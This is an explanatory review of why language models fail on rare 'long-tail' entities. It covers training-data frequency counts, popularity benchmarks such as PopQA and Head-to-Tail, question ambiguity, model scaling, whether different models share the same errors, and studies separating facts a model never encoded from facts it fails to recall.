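# Rare entities that language models trained on web text do not know, and whether different models fail on the same ones

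## What a long-tail entity is and how a model can fail on it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about famous people, places and works far better than questions about obscure ones. The usual explanation is that models learn facts from text, mostly web text, in which obscure things appear only a few times. In this field, an entity is anything with a name, such as a person, town, novel or company. Researchers call an entity "long-tail" if it appears in few of the documents a model learned from.

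Developers train different models on much the same web text, so the models may well lack the same facts. This matters to anyone who checks one model's answer by asking another. The harm depends on what the models output when they lack a fact. An answer of "I don't know" does far less harm than a confident falsehood, and two different falsehoods do less harm than the same falsehood from both models.

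### How a model acquires a fact

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words. The training software cuts this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model assign a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Training then tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$-\sum_{i} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

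The sum, called the loss, is larger when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that came next. After each batch of text, the software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that text slightly more probable. If many documents give Florence as Dante's birthplace, a higher probability for "Florence" after "Dante was born in" lowers the loss. The parameters come to encode the fact as a by-product of these adjustments, since no step in training explicitly stores facts.

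One sentence does little. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), a model gains a fact in small increments, one for each time the fact occurs in training, and loses part of each increment as training moves on to other text. A common fact comes round again before the last increment has faded, and a rare one may not. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, put this in terms of the size of the push: the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to the fact's share of the corpus, so adjustments from commoner text tend to overwrite it. (This is a simplification, since the push from a sentence also shrinks once the model predicts the sentence well.)

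The survey gives a second reason, which is more directly relevant to what a model outputs when it lacks a fact. For a rare fact, the model can often reach a lower loss by predicting a generic continuation than by predicting the true name. Suppose a corpus mentions thousands of painters who worked in Paris and contains a single mention of a painter who worked in Limoges. When the model has not learned where a painter worked, "Paris" is usually the right guess, but it is wrong for the painter from Limoges.

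### Why most entities are rare

In a large text, a word's count is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common. This is Zipf's law, the case $\alpha = 1$ of a power law, in which the count at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. *Finding trends and statistical patterns in name mentions in news* (2015) gives counts of people's names in a newspaper over 2010–2012, which also follow a power law, with an exponent of 0.7. At that exponent, the thousandth most mentioned name gets about 1/126 as many mentions as the first.

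Entity counts in training text have the same lopsided shape. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) built a training corpus from English Wikipedia and counted the hyperlinks to each entity. About 4.3 million entities had at least one link. Roughly three-quarters of those had ten or fewer, and only 13,000, or 0.3%, had more than a thousand. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) searched Dolma, an open 11-terabyte corpus drawn from many sources, for the entities in Wikidata5M, a subset of the public database Wikidata. About two-thirds of the named entities occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times. These counts include only entities that somebody thought worth a database entry, so the real tail must be longer.

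One long-standing explanation for this steepness is that attention attracts more attention. *Local network growth* (2026) illustrates it with a web surfer who follows links from page to page and sometimes adds a link to a page just visited. Even though the surfer uses no ranking of pages, a page with many incoming links lies on more of the possible routes, so it gets more visits and then more links.

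A short derivation shows how this leads to a power law. Let one new page appear at each time step, starting with one link, and let every page gain links in proportion to the number it already has. The total number of links grows in proportion to the time $t$, so a page with $k$ links gains new ones at a rate of $\beta k / t$, where $\beta$ is a constant. For the page that appeared at step $r$, this gives

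$$k_r(t) = \left(\frac{t}{r}\right)^{\beta}$$

Older pages have more links, so $r$ is also the page's rank by number of links. That number therefore falls as $r^{-\beta}$, the power law above. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), researchers have applied the same principle to other quantities, including city sizes and citations of scientific articles.

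The mechanism describes links rather than mentions, but the same loop could plausibly arise among writers, who write about people they have read about. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) re-examines an earlier study's raw data on six networks and finds that five clearly do not support the rule, because it held for poorly connected members and reversed for well-connected ones. For language models, the lopsided distribution matters whatever its cause, and researchers have counted it directly.

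There is no agreed point at which the tail begins, as Badhe and colleagues note. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers one sensible convention. It ranks entities by popularity and divides them into head, torso and tail where the running total reaches one third and two thirds of all popularity. When titles in the film database IMDb are ranked by viewers' votes, the head holds 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million, or 99.9% of the list. A random sample of these titles would therefore come almost entirely from the tail. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced the widely used question set PopQA, had to give popular entities extra weight to include enough of them. A model's average score on any such set therefore depends a good deal on how the entities were sampled.

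### How researchers measure rarity

The most direct measure counts the documents that could have taught the model the fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) call a document relevant to a question if it mentions both the entity asked about and the answer entity. For a question about Dante's birthplace, a relevant document mentions both Dante and Florence. They ran entity-linking software, which matches stretches of text to entries in a database, over entire corpora to list the documents that mention each entity. For each question, they then counted the documents that appear on both entities' lists.

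A document can pass this test without stating the fact, for instance if it only describes Dante's exile from Florence. When Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some pertinent information. They also excluded questions with a count of zero, usually a sign that the software had failed to recognise a name. Their counts are therefore a decent guide to which facts appear in few documents, but can't show which facts are missing entirely.

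A simpler but coarser measure counts mentions of the entity alone. A footballer's name may appear in thousands of match reports that never give his birthplace. Searching by name also miscounts mentions. In an example from Gottesman and colleagues, a search for the full name of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, misses passages that call it "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city. Adding aliases to the search helps only if they are unambiguous. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used another language model to remove aliases such as "us" for the United States. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts mentions of an entity under all its names separately from mentions under the name used in the question, since a singer can be common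 under a stage name but rare under a legal one.

Both counts require access to the training corpus, and counting relevant documents also requires knowing where each document begins and ends. Most developers keep their training data private, but exact counts exist for a few open models, such as the OLMo series from the research institute Ai2, whose training text anyone can download. Kandpal and colleagues could only estimate the counts for OpenAI's GPT-3, by scaling up those from a smaller public corpus.

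Wikipedia page views are the common substitute. They are free, and they work for closed models as well as open ones. PopQA uses them for both the subject of each question and its answer, according to *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024). *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) offers some support for the practice. It compares page views with the probability that 22 models assign to entities' names, and reports an average rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation.

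Page views look much worse within the tail itself. Mozafari and colleagues compared them with mention counts in OLMo's corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens and found a rank correlation of about 0.76 overall but only 0.10 among the rarest entities. For each type of entity, the researchers kept only the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, so an ordering that separated these two groups but was random within each would already have an overall correlation of 0.75. (With ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1, the groups' averages are 1/4 and 3/4, which gives a variance between groups of 1/16 out of a total of 1/12.) The low figure comes from a narrow band of entities, which shrinks correlations, but the popular group was also a selected band and its correlation was 0.41. Page views can therefore separate famous entities from obscure ones, but it would be rash to use them to rank the obscure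 ones. *Unsupervised Context Retrieval for Long-tail Entities* (2019) also points out that many entities have no Wikipedia coverage, so they have no page views to count.

### One question, two models

Researchers mostly test which facts a model has learned with closed-book questions, a term from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). The model receives only the question, with no search engine or supporting passage, and must answer from its parameters. When a chatbot looks things up on the web, the test is open-book.

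The result is evidence of what the parameters hold, but not proof. A right answer can be a lucky guess, such as "Paris" in answer to a question about a painter. A wrong answer does not show that the fact is missing, because the model may have encoded it but fail to recall it when the question is worded differently.

Sun and colleagues sort a model's responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in which the model says it does not know or refuses to answer. They define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Other studies use different denominators, such as attempted answers only, which can change the rate a great deal for a model that abstains often. A wrong answer counts as a confident error if the model shows no sign of doubt or repeats the answer consistently when asked again.

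Two models can produce more combinations of outcomes than one. Suppose Orla Venning, an invented botanical illustrator, was born in Ludlow, and a handful of web pages mention this. A user asks two models where she was born.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Ludlow | Ludlow | Agreement |
| One right, one wrong | Ludlow | Hereford | Conflict |
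| Both wrong, different answers | Hereford | Bristol | Conflict |
| Both wrong, same answer | London | London | Agreement |
| One right, one abstains | Ludlow | "I don't know" | One answer, unconfirmed |
| One wrong, one abstains | London | "I don't know" | One answer, unconfirmed |
| Both abstain | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | No answer |

A shared gap is a question that both models fail to answer correctly, whether they give wrong answers or abstain. A same-answer error is a shared gap on which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose Hereford, Bristol and London are all wrong answers to a question. If one model answers Hereford and the other Bristol, if one answers London and the other abstains, or if both abstain, the question is only a shared gap. If both answer London, it is also a same-answer error. Writers on the subject often confuse the two, and so treat a finding that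 two models fail on the same questions as a finding that they make the same mistakes.

A user who sees two models give conflicting answers, or sees one abstain, has reason to be cautious, even though the conflict does not show which model is wrong. If both models give the same wrong answer, the user cannot tell it from a right one by comparing them. The user might still notice a mistake about a famous person, from general knowledge or from the next web page they read, but few people could notice one about Orla Venning.

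A little arithmetic shows how much agreement is worth. Let $c$ be the share of questions that both models answer correctly and $s$ the share on which they give the same wrong answer. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{c}{c+s}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for famous people $c$ is 90% and $s$ is 1%. When the models agree, they are right about 99% of the time. For obscure people, let $c$ be 10% and $s$ 5%. When the models agree, they are right only two times in three. A modest rate of same-answer errors makes agreement less reliable in the tail because there are few correct answers to outweigh it. The formula does not include the rate of shared gaps, so if both models fail on 80% of the questions but never give the same wrong answer, they rarely agree but are always right when they do.

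Two models can give the same wrong answer by chance. If they draw their wrong answers independently from the same distribution, with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the chance of a match is $\sum_i p_i^2$. With London at 50% and ten other towns at 5% each, the chance is 27.5%. If each model always outputs its most probable answer, and that answer is London for both, they match every time. Chance matches are therefore much more likely on questions with a few obvious wrong answers, such as someone's occupation, than on questions with thousands, such as the name of someone's father.

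Some wrong answers are especially likely because they are correct for a better-known entity with the same name. In an example from Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, and answered Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a more famous novel of the same title. The right answer is Stuart Woods. Any model whose training text has much more about Palahniuk's book than about Woods's is liable to make the same mistake, so checking the answer with another such model could easily confirm the error.

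## How accuracy falls with the number of training documents

A language model's accuracy on a factual question rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training documents that mention both the entity asked about and the answer. Kandpal and colleagues showed this in 2022, and most later work on rare entities builds on their result. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, the GPT-Neo family from the research group EleutherAI, and BLOOM, an open multilingual family with up to 176 billion parameters. These models are older and far weaker than current chatbots, but the study still matters because the researchers could search the training text of GPT-Neo and BLOOM, which outsiders can't do for most commercial models.

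### From a corpus to a curve

Kandpal and colleagues first ran DBpedia Spotlight, an entity-linking program, over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The text included the Pile (GPT-Neo's training data), the English part of BLOOM's corpus, and C4 (a filtered web crawl).

The questions came from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each question needs one entity to stand for what it asks about and one to stand for the answer, and the choice isn't always obvious. "In what city was the poet Dante born?" has three accepted answers: Florence, City of Florence and Italy. The pipeline handles it as follows:

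1. Join the question and all its accepted answers into one passage and link the entities in it, since the extra context makes the linking more accurate.
2. Take the entity that occurs most often among the accepted answers, here Florence, as the answer entity.
3. From the entities in the question, take the one that shares the most documents with Florence, here Dante.
4. Count the documents that mention both.
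5. Discard the question if the program found no entity in the question or the answer, or if the count is zero.

The third step tends to inflate the counts, because it always picks the best-connected candidate. Only about a third of the hand-checked documents contained the full answer, so a count of ten may include only three or four documents from which the model could have learned the fact. BLOOM's counts also err in the other direction, because they leave out its training documents in other languages.

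The researchers then gave each model four sample questions with their answers, followed by the test question, and the model continued the text. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer. The researchers grouped the TriviaQA questions by document count into bins that each covered a tenfold range, and dropped any bin with fewer than 500 questions.

The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. On a logarithmic curve like this, going from 10 documents to 20 adds about 3 points, while adding 10 documents to 10,000 makes almost no difference. Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate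 as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

Kandpal and colleagues also tried counting the question entity alone and the answer entity alone. Both counts correlated with accuracy across all questions, but the correlation disappeared among questions with fewer than five relevant documents. They concluded that the simpler counts work only because common entities tend to appear alongside many other entities.

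### Whether rare questions are simply harder

A correlation of this kind could instead arise because questions about obscure things are harder in themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues tried to rule this out by measuring how accurately people answered. They took Natural Questions items that five annotators had answered and scored one annotator's answer against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in models.

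This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them. Their scores measure how easily a reader can find the answer on a page, whereas the models had to produce it from memory. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that people did better on rare entities because the pages are shorter and the questions tend to be simpler. The comparison makes it unlikely that the rare questions are confusingly worded, but it can't show that their answers are no harder to remember or guess. It also wouldn't reveal ambiguous names, because an annotator who has the page already knows which John Smith the question is about.

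The researchers also gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare questions, which shows that the models could at least understand them. With the passage, accuracy fell slightly as the document count rose, as it had for the human annotators. This decline may not be general. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of the small open model nanochat, finds that accuracy generally increases with the frequency of the answer in the training text even when the model has a passage to read.

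A better test keeps the questions the same and changes the training text. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents, drew 100 from each group, and deleted every document relevant to these questions, which removed about 30% of C4. Nearly all of the deleted text must have been relevant to the questions with the most documents, since 100 questions with at most ten documents each account for at most 1,000 documents. The researchers then trained a second model of the same size on the remaining text.

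On questions that originally had many relevant documents, the second model was much less accurate than the first. The questions were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which would have made it slightly worse at everything, and the comparison has no control group of questions whose documents stayed in the training data. Still, it's hard to attribute a large drop to shorter training, because changing the amount of data by a moderate factor usually has a small effect on accuracy, as Kandpal and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper.

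The two models scored about the same on questions with few relevant documents. The first model was already doing badly on those questions and had little accuracy to lose, so the similar scores don't show that documents are unimportant for rare facts. A small effect would also have been hard to detect, because with 100 questions in a bin, the margin of error on an accuracy can reach 10 points. The experiment shows that removing thousands of documents sharply lowers a model's accuracy on common facts, but it doesn't show how many documents would have to be added to teach a model a rare one.

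### Counts for newer models

Later studies have repeated the counting with more precise methods. *NanoKnow* counts a document only if a language model confirms that it contains the answer. By these counts, nanochat's closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers were frequent in the training text as on questions whose answers were rare.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only where both of its entities occur in the same sentence. This excludes a long article that mentions Dante at the top and Florence at the bottom, but also a sentence such as "He was born in Florence". The researchers trained their own models on the corpus they had counted, so they could estimate how often a fact had appeared in the training data by any given point in training. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* extends the comparison of counts with accuracy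 to two more recent open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. It excludes entities with a count of zero, as Kandpal and colleagues do, so its curves start at one mention.

The largest recent count comes from Mozafari and colleagues, who searched the training text of two OLMo models for 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products. Indexing the text occupied 16 computers for a week. The researchers did not ask factual questions. They asked how popular each entity was, to see whether a model's judgment follows the number of mentions in its training text. In one version the model gave a score from 0 to 1,000. In the other it chose the more popular of two entities, and the researchers converted millions of such choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. This assigns each entity a strength $s$ such that

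$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

For the larger OLMo model, with 32 billion parameters, the ranking from paired choices had a correlation of 0.80 with the mention counts. A ranking that only separated the sample's common group from its rare group would have a correlation of 0.75. Among the rarest entities alone, the correlation was 0.31 overall, 0.48 for products and 0.14 for people. The model's judgment of an obscure person was therefore almost unrelated to how often that person appeared in the corpus.

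Even 0.31 is better than the 0.10 for Wikipedia page views among the same entities. An OLMo model can therefore rank entities by their frequency in its own training text somewhat better than page views can, which suggests that its parameters retain some trace of an entity's frequency, even for very rare entities. This is little evidence that the model knows facts about them, since it could judge correctly that one village is more obscure than another without encoding anything else about either. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow training exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity, but their table doesn't quite support this, because it compares both the judgments and page views with exposure but never with each other.

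### Accuracy by popularity

Researchers who could not count the training documents that mention an entity have plotted accuracy against the entity's popularity instead. The two best-known benchmarks that do this are now mostly of historical interest, because the models tested on them are several generations old.

PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, has about 14,000 questions built from templates for 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. A version of GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular entities. Accuracy rose steadily with popularity on questions about directors, but was high at every level of popularity on questions about which country something is in. A place name often indicates its country, so a model can answer without having learned anything about the place. How steeply measured accuracy falls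 therefore depends partly on how many of the questions a model can guess well.

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun and colleagues put some 18,000 questions to 16 models. GPT-4 answered 40.3% correctly for the most popular group of entities, 33.4% for the middle group and 19.0% for the tail. Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, went from 16.2% to 13.2% and then 6.1%. Again the average hides very different curves:

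| GPT-4's accuracy, share of all questions | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3% | 55.0% | 10.9% |
| Books | 22.8% | 24.3% | 16.9% |
| Academic works and people | 15.8% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| General encyclopedia topics | 47.6% | 36.5% | 27.3% |

Accuracy drops sharply from the torso to the tail for films but hardly declines for books. Even on the most popular tenth of the head, GPT-4 answered only 46% of questions correctly. These figures also depend on the instructions. Sun and colleagues told the models to answer "unsure" when they were not confident, and GPT-4 abstained on about 65% of the tail questions. It might have guessed some of those correctly, so the accuracies are best read as the share of facts a model would state when allowed to answer "unsure".

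### How much of the fall is ambiguity

Rare entities are often people and places with common names, so a question such as "What is John Smith's occupation?" has many right answers. If the benchmark accepts only the occupation of one obscure John Smith, a model that has learned it could still be marked wrong for giving another John Smith's. Ambiguous questions could therefore account for some of the measured fall in accuracy.

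In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found that between 8% and 30% of the long-tail questions in three popular benchmarks, including PopQA, name an entity that shares its name with another. When they added details to identify the intended entity and tested recent models again, accuracy improved by up to 24.7%.

The problem extends beyond names. *A²Search* (2025) estimates that 14.7% of questions in PopQA, 12.7% in Natural Questions and 7.0% in TriviaQA have a valid answer that the benchmark doesn't accept. These estimates are rough because they come from an automatic check on answers by models that search for evidence, but they also cast doubt on the questions that Kandpal and colleagues used.

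It is possible to put a limit on the damage. Suppose a share $a$ of the tail questions is ambiguous and, as the worst case, a model gets no credit for any of them. If its measured accuracy is $m$, its accuracy on the clear questions is

$$\frac{m}{1-a}$$

For GPT-3 on the least popular part of PopQA, $m$ is 19%. If $a$ is 30%, the top of the range in *LongTailQA*, the corrected accuracy is 27%. GPT-3's overall score of 35% implies that it scored about 41% on the other 10,000 or so questions. The correction therefore narrows the gap from 22 points to 14. Ambiguity accounts for little more than a third of the fall, even under assumptions chosen to maximize its effect.

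The same formula shows that ambiguity could explain all of BLOOM's drop from 55% to 25% only if it made more than half of the rare questions unanswerable. That seems unlikely, because TriviaQA questions often include several clues. For example, one question asks for an architect's New York building and describes it as "the tallest brick building in the world in 1930".

Another of Xion and colleagues' results points the same way. Models that retrieve text before answering gained significantly more from the added details than models working from memory. A retrieval system that receives only a common name can easily fetch a page about the wrong person, and a better description fixes that. If models working from memory had mostly encoded the facts and been confused about who was meant, the description should have helped them a great deal as well. (The description may also have helped for a less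 interesting reason, since a detail that identifies someone can be a clue to the answer.)

Rare entities remain hard even in benchmarks designed to avoid ambiguous names. Sun and colleagues added identifying details where a name could mislead, such as a book's year of publication, and still found that GPT-4 was half as accurate on tail entities as on head entities. Their question about *Choke* gave the year, but GPT-4 named the author of the more famous novel with that title. Because the question was clear, this error counts as a real failure.

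More recently, in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions sorted into seven tiers of obscurity. An audit of early drafts showed that about 12% of the obscure questions drawn from Wikidata gave only an ambiguous name, so Li rewrote the templates to add a qualifier, such as a year or country. A second, automatic audit flagged another 89 questions, mostly in the harder tiers. Li uses the scores to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them, and dropping the 89 questions changed the estimates for the leading models by less than 5%. The remaining ambiguity therefore had little effect on how the models compare, though it may have lowered all their scores a little.

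### Whether larger models close the gap

If rare facts are hard to learn, a larger model might still learn them. Kandpal and colleagues took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the number of parameters $N$. The points lay almost perfectly on a line of the form

$$A = a + b \log_{10} N$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). Extending the line until it reached the accuracy of the human annotators, or of a strong system trained for the task, gave more than $10^{18}$ parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. The introduction to the same paper gives a quadrillion, or $10^{15}$, as an example of the scale needed for competitive accuracy.

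A factor of a thousand between two statements of one estimate is a good reason not to lean on either. Solving the equation for $N$ puts the target accuracy in an exponent:

$$N = 10^{(A-a)/b}$$

If a tenfold increase in model size adds only a few points of accuracy, then raising the target by three times that many points multiplies the required size by a thousand. The target was also a strange one for a model working from memory, because the annotators had the page in front of them and the trained system looked up passages too.

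*When Not to Trust Language Models* is even more pessimistic about increasing model size. On the 4,000 PopQA questions about the least popular entities, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16% and GPT-3 scored 19%, while accuracy on popular entities rose clearly with size. Kandpal and colleagues knew of this work but maintained that scaling was highly beneficial for rare entities.

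The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Natural Questions is mostly about well-known things and its rare questions are less obscure than PopQA's. Some of the 15% to 19% accuracy on PopQA will also come from correct guesses, which larger models don't necessarily make more often. Both results would follow if accuracy on a fact stays near its minimum until a model is large enough, then rises and levels off. Accuracy would still be near the minimum for all three models on PopQA's least popular questions, but already rising with model size for BLOOM on the rare questions in Natural Questions.

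Two studies from 2026 support a curve of this shape. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A verification service checked each reference against online catalogues, and another language model judged its relevance. (One of the authors co-founded the service, but the others ran the check on its reliability, in which it agreed with human raters 94% of the time and never passed a fabricated reference.) The product of the two scores, a quality between 0 and 1, fitted the formula

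$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0, steepest at 0.5 and flat again near 1. The researchers fitted it to 16 models from four open families, and it explains about 60% of the variation.

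The ratio of the coefficients is $0.46/1.48 \approx 0.31$, and $10^{0.31}$ is about 2, so having ten times as many published works on a topic improves the references about as much as doubling the size of the model. In the steepest part of the curve, a tenfold increase in works adds $0.46/4$, or 11 to 12 points. That is close to the 10 points per tenfold step in BLOOM's results, but the two studies measure different things and the match may be a coincidence.

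DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues calculate that raising the dropout score to 0.90 would take roughly 50 trillion parameters. Putting the published, rounded coefficients into the formula gives about 33 trillion, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. Both figures are far below the $10^{18}$ parameters that Kandpal and colleagues estimated for a different task. A straight line fitted to the lower bend of an S-shaped curve overestimates the size needed because it misses the steeper part that follows.

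This design probably makes the effect of frequency look larger than it is. A model asked about climate change can offer the ten most famous works out of more than a million, while one asked about rural school dropout has only 32 to choose from. The second task would be harder even if the model remembered every work equally well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that $S$ mixes how often a topic comes up with how many facts there are to know about it. They avoid part of this problem in another measurement, which covers only the real papers that models named. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters named less-cited papers than the version with 8 billion, with a median of 806 citations compared with 2,419.

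Li's results show a separate S-shaped curve for each of seven tiers of obscurity. Averaged over all the tiers, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by 15.9 points across 93 open models. In the easiest tier, where most models already did well, the gain was only 7 points. It was 30 in the fourth tier, 8 in the sixth and 2 in the seventh, where nearly all the open models were still at the bottom of the curve. Someone who tested these models only on the seventh tier would therefore conclude that size doesn't help with rare facts, despite the large gain in the fourth.

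The way the questions were sorted somewhat exaggerates these steps. Li assigned each question to a tier according to which of six reference models could answer it. The fourth tier, for example, contains questions that a model with 235 billion parameters got right and one with 32 billion got wrong, and the seventh contains those that even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest reference model, got wrong. The tiers therefore can't substitute for a count of documents, but they do show that recent models still fail on rare entities. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 67% of the sixth tier, but the best models in the study reached only 22% to 28% on the seventh, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses. Many of the hardest questions ask for the field of a computer scientist with a few dozen citations, plus one real paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person.

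*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) estimates the popularity above which a model answers 60% of PopQA questions correctly. Within a family of models, this threshold fell as models got larger, roughly as a power of the number of parameters, at a rate that differed between families. Each lower level of popularity contains many more entities, so a larger model with only a modestly lower threshold can learn about far more entities than a smaller one and still fail on most of those that exist.

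Li compared factual recall in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no clear improvement over time among models of equal size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 95% confidence interval rules out increases above about 4 points a year. On reasoning tests, by contrast, newer models match older ones many times as large. If Li's result holds up, newer models know more obscure facts mainly because they are bigger, not because they are better trained, and the age of BLOOM and GPT-Neo is a weaker objection to the original curve than it first appears.

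All of these scores count an abstention as a failure, which matters more as developers train models to be cautious. In Li's test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% and the later Claude Opus 4.8 only 61.9%. Li attributes most of the decline to the newer model's much more frequent "I don't know" answers. Accuracy can also understate what a model has encoded if the model fails to recall it. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of the sixth-tier questions correctly when it replied directly and 46.4% when it reasoned first. The gain was unusually large, as the average over 30 such pairs of models was only 2.3 points on the whole test. Reasoning adds no facts to the parameters, so unless the extra correct answers were all guesses, the model had encoded some of those facts and failed to recall them when it answered directly.

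## Whether the rare fact is missing or stored but not recalled

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish a fact the model never encoded from one it encoded but can't recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested encoding and recall separately. They found that leading models had encoded almost all the Wikipedia facts in the test, including the rare ones, and that most of these models' errors were failures of recall. Researchers had long taken low scores on rare entities to mean that the facts were missing.

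### One fact, six questions

One of the paper's examples is that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Two prompts test whether a model has encoded such a fact. The first gives the model a Wikipedia passage about Oasis to continue, cut off just before the club's name. The second replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about where the band first played, because a chatbot might continue the passage sensibly without naming the club. Both prompts imitate the context in which the model probably learned the fact.

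Four more questions, asked without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask where Oasis played its first gig, each in different words. The other two name the club and ask for the band, as in "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Calderon and colleagues include these reversed questions because of the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

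The model answers each question eight times, and another language model marks the answers. With $c$ correct and $i$ incorrect answers, the grade is

$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

Abstentions and partly correct answers, which are rare, don't count either way. A model encodes the fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the passage. It knows the fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on all four questions without the passage:

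$$\text{encodes: } \max(g_1, g_2) > 0.5 \qquad \text{knows: } \min(g_3, g_4, g_5, g_6) > 0.5$$

The researchers asked the four knowledge questions both with and without "thinking", the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. They tested encoding only without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the club from other facts, for example that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk.

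Each fact then falls into one of five profiles. If a model completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking, the profile is direct recall. If it completes the passage but gets a question wrong, such as naming the wrong band when asked about the Boardwalk, the profile is recall with thinking if thinking corrects the mistake, and recall failure if it doesn't. If the model can't complete the passage, the profile is encoding failure, unless thinking leads it to the right answers, which the paper calls inference without encoding.

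The full benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts and asks ten questions about each, the six above plus multiple-choice versions of the last four. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and wrote the questions. It used web search to discard a fact if any of its questions had more than one valid answer. Thirteen models produced about 4.5 million responses.

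| Profile, as a share of facts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

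The Gemini 3 models and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall 26% of all facts, and GPT-5 34%, though the paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%. GPT-5.2 encoded only 92%, so newer models don't always encode more.

Figures from Calderon and colleagues suggest that the larger of Google's open Gemma 3 models recall a greater share of the facts they have encoded. The smallest model recalled about 10% of them, even with thinking, and the largest recalled 59%. The researchers nevertheless conclude that making a model larger adds to what it stores without necessarily improving recall. Recall failures did become more common as a share of all facts, but because the larger models had encoded so many more facts.

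### How the definitions widen the gap

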